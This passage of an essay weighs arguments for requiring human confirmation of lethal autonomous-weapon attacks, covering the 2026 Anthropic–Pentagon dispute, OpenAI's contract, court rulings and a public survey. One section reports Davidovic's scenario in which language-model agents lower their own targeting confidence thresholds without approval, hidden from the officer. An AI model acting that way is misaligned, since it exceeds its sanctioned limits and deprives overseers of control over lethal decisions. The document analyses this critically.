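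Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. This might make senior officers more careful about what they deploy. Relatives would also know who was responsible for the death, though not why it happened, and that person would be punished for a weapon's choice they could neither foresee nor control.

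A second reason is dignity. In his later article *Robots and respect*, Sparrow asks whether killing by machine fails to respect the enemy's humanity. The strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a commander's means of killing, what counts as respect depends largely on convention, as it does in the treatment of dead bodies. Sparrow accepts that this makes the case weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but considers it strong enough to justify a ban.

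A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. For example, somebody chooses the barracks that a cruise missile hits, but nobody considers the particular soldier asleep inside. Defenders of dignity also have to say whether they would still require approval if it led to more civilian deaths, and how many extra deaths the added respect would justify.

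The most practical reason to require human confirmation is that today's machines make too many mistakes. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as the company's view in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He writes that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but also that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. This reason could no longer apply once the technology improves, but Amodei doesn't say what error rate would be low enough for each kind of target, or who would judge that a system had reached it.

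### Can approval become a formality?

Sparrow pointed out in 2007 that human approval doesn't fully solve the responsibility problem. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because software has marked an aircraft as hostile on a display. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how much we can blame the pilot.

*Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar's April 2026 article on the law site Opinio Juris, makes a similar criticism of targeting aids. She objects to software that produces finished target profiles, because these give the officer a conclusion without the context needed to test it, so approval becomes a "nominal input". She does not object to software that only displays intelligence, since the officer still has to work out who is a lawful target. She does not call for a ban, but she also argues that armed forces use the officer's presence to make controversial systems look legitimate.

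The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to that officer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light led operators to believe that a stuck-open valve had closed. The operators received much of the blame. Requiring approval could likewise meet Sparrow's demand for a responsible person by providing a scapegoat.

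Newer software may leave the officer even less to decide. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, examines agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps, give tasks to sensors and store records of earlier missions. With older software, programmers decide in advance how uncertain the system must be before it consults a person. An agent can interpret that rule itself. If its records show that tree shade changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle on an earlier mission, it might accept a lower level of confidence next time, or send another sensor to check, without a person's approval. The officer who sees the final recommendation may not know that the standard has changed.

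Davidovic proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation for why a force hit one target and not another. If an AI agent gathered and interpreted the data, its work explains the choice better than an officer's approval does. Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles where lives are at stake, but considers a ban unrealistic.

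It is unclear how far militaries have got with this. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's command software, is built around such an agent. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, which Davidovic quotes, the Pentagon promised to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Villar and Davidovic are persuasive about how approval can fail, but it doesn't always fail. A finished target profile hides the context when the officer can't open the intelligence behind it or doesn't have time to read it. Reviewers with independent evidence can catch many errors, and even a poor reviewer stops some wrong attacks. Villar and Davidovic's criticism is therefore a reason to improve approval rather than drop it.

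### Is lawful use enough?

The US government considers existing law and its own flexible standard of "appropriate" human judgement sufficient. The Lieber Institute essay on US policy adds that too much attention to technical "control" of a machine can obscure the more important rule that commanders and operators answer for lethal decisions. It illustrates the need for flexibility with a defensive counter-drone system in a high-threat area, which may need less live human input than a loitering munition in a city.

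The main weakness is that the Pentagon writes the policy, applies it and can change it. Congress has mainly asked for information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress would still have to pass a law to block a change.

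"Appropriate" judgement can also become a formality. The Lieber Institute essay cites the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's names and warns that reviews under the flexible US standard could become similarly cursory. It suggests minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions, which would add some of the fixed requirements that US negotiators have resisted.

### Could a ban cost lives?

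Arkin, the roboticist who points out that a machine needn't shoot out of fear, argues that if robots came to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. In 2013, he supported a moratorium until the technology met that standard, but not a permanent ban.

Arkin's comparison with frightened soldiers leaves out pilots who fly drones from a bunker. They aren't in immediate danger either, and they can still look at each target unless jamming cuts the link. The Russian pilots' attacks on civilians in Kherson support Arkin on one point, since they show that people can behave terribly without being frightened. A drone that attacked only tanks would have spared those civilians. But the commanders who tolerated the attacks would also choose the drone's target profile.

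There is no good evidence yet that targeting aids reduce civilian deaths, let alone that autonomous weapons would. To see why this matters, take an invented example in which a war kills 1,000 civilians a year, and autonomous weapons would either cut that to 600 or raise it to 1,800. An army that adopted them immediately would save 400 lives a year in the good case and cause 800 extra deaths a year in the bad one, so it should expect to save lives only if the good case is more than two-thirds likely. If a year of testing could reliably show which case was true, waiting would mean 400 avoidable deaths in the good case but would prevent 800 extra deaths in the bad one. This favours Arkin's moratorium over both immediate use and a ban that no evidence could lift.

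The four positions would treat three familiar cases differently:

| Position | Gun that shoots down missiles | Drone that hunts tanks in a fenced strip | Officer who approves a name after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must confirm each lethal attack | Accept, since a missile has no crew | Reject, since tanks have crews | Accept |
| Approval can be a formality | Little objection | Depends on the judgement people used before launch | Reject |
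| Lawful use is enough | Accept | Accept if lawful | Accept only if the officer did everything feasible to verify |
| Machines may do better | Accept | Accept once tests show fewer wrongful deaths | Depends on how many errors get through |

As the last column shows, a rule that required only human confirmation would allow the 20-second approval, which could kill a family at home, and forbid the tank-hunting drone even in an empty desert. But the rule is clear, and a commander has much less room to stretch "a person must approve each attack" than "appropriate judgement". It is a reasonable default for attacks on people and vehicles if a second rule states what the approving officer must check.

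### What did Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about?

In 2026, a contract dispute set Anthropic's argument about unreliability against the Pentagon's view that it is enough for a use to be lawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

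In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so reliability wasn't its only reason.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in the court's order, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would label it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national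 security.

The Pentagon said it wasn't seeking the weapons Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But "involvement" requires much less than confirmation, because a commander who launches a drone and never hears from it again has still been involved. Anthropic said the Pentagon's last contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

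The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed largely about who decides how the military uses Anthropic's product. The Pentagon can fairly argue that a supplier shouldn't determine how an elected government fights a war, and Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. Anthropic can fairly answer that a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The two claims are compatible if the Pentagon buys from another company, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

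Anthropic's line does not restrict most targeting aids. Amodei's statement supports partially autonomous weapons and the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and Villar criticizes the statement for this. The war against Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline, while Claude was still part of Maven. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covered how carefully officers checked the targets.

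### What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI reached its own deal at the end of February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a red line against using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract it quotes allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each shot, so that clause may rule out very little.

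OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to current rules on autonomous weapons even if those rules later change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears incorrect. The published wording supports them, because it gives the directive's date in the sentence about testing but gives no date in the sentence about human control.

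The agreement relies more on technical limits. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety software around them, and its security-cleared staff take part. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its link, but a program in the cloud could still assign targets to a hundred connected drones.

Anthropic's terms had stronger wording, but OpenAI's deal probably does better on enforcement. OpenAI can update the software that detects forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

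### What have the courts decided?

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California set aside one designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

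On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that a 2018 law covers the risk that a supplier will "manipulate" a product in a way that denies the government its use, even if the supplier means well. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about subversion and deception, and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions.

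Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

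Anthropic has lost its Pentagon business for now. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces an April court order, which states that the department had cancelled its contracts with the company. MeriTalk reported that the designation also stops defence contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Yet Lin noted in August that the government was discussing using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in a range of sensitive areas.

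Neither court ruled on whether a person should confirm lethal attacks. The dispute does show that a supplier's terms are an unreliable way to require this, because the Pentagon can replace the supplier. A company may know better than its customer how its model fails, but only a law or treaty could bind every supplier and the armed forces.

### What does the public think?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026, and the researchers registered their plan beforehand. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

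| Degree of automation | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identify possible targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Suggest ways to attack during combat |
| Autonomous | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

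Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries. Across the six uses, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions mostly opposed the fully autonomous system, not military AI in general. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw more danger in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity.

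The six descriptions differ in more than lethality and automation. Jamming a radio and planning an evacuation are different jobs, so automation may not explain the whole difference in their ratings. The autonomous weapon is described as destroying "enemy units", which leaves out the possibility that it attacks a civilian bus. The descriptions of the lethal targeting aids omit how long a person checks each suggestion. Respondents were therefore rating approval and autonomy as they are supposed to work.

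The survey can't settle the moral question, partly because how many people believe that human approval catches mistakes has no bearing on whether it does. Someone who prefers human approval for that reason should reconsider if it catches very few. Majorities can also be wrong about what people owe to their enemies.

Public opinion may still have some legal weight. Under the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899, "the dictates of public conscience" help to protect people in cases the treaties don't cover. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners cite the clause against autonomous weapons. But a rating on a seven-point scale falls short of a considered moral judgement, and the survey didn't include anyone in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran, where people are far more likely to be killed by a wrong decision.
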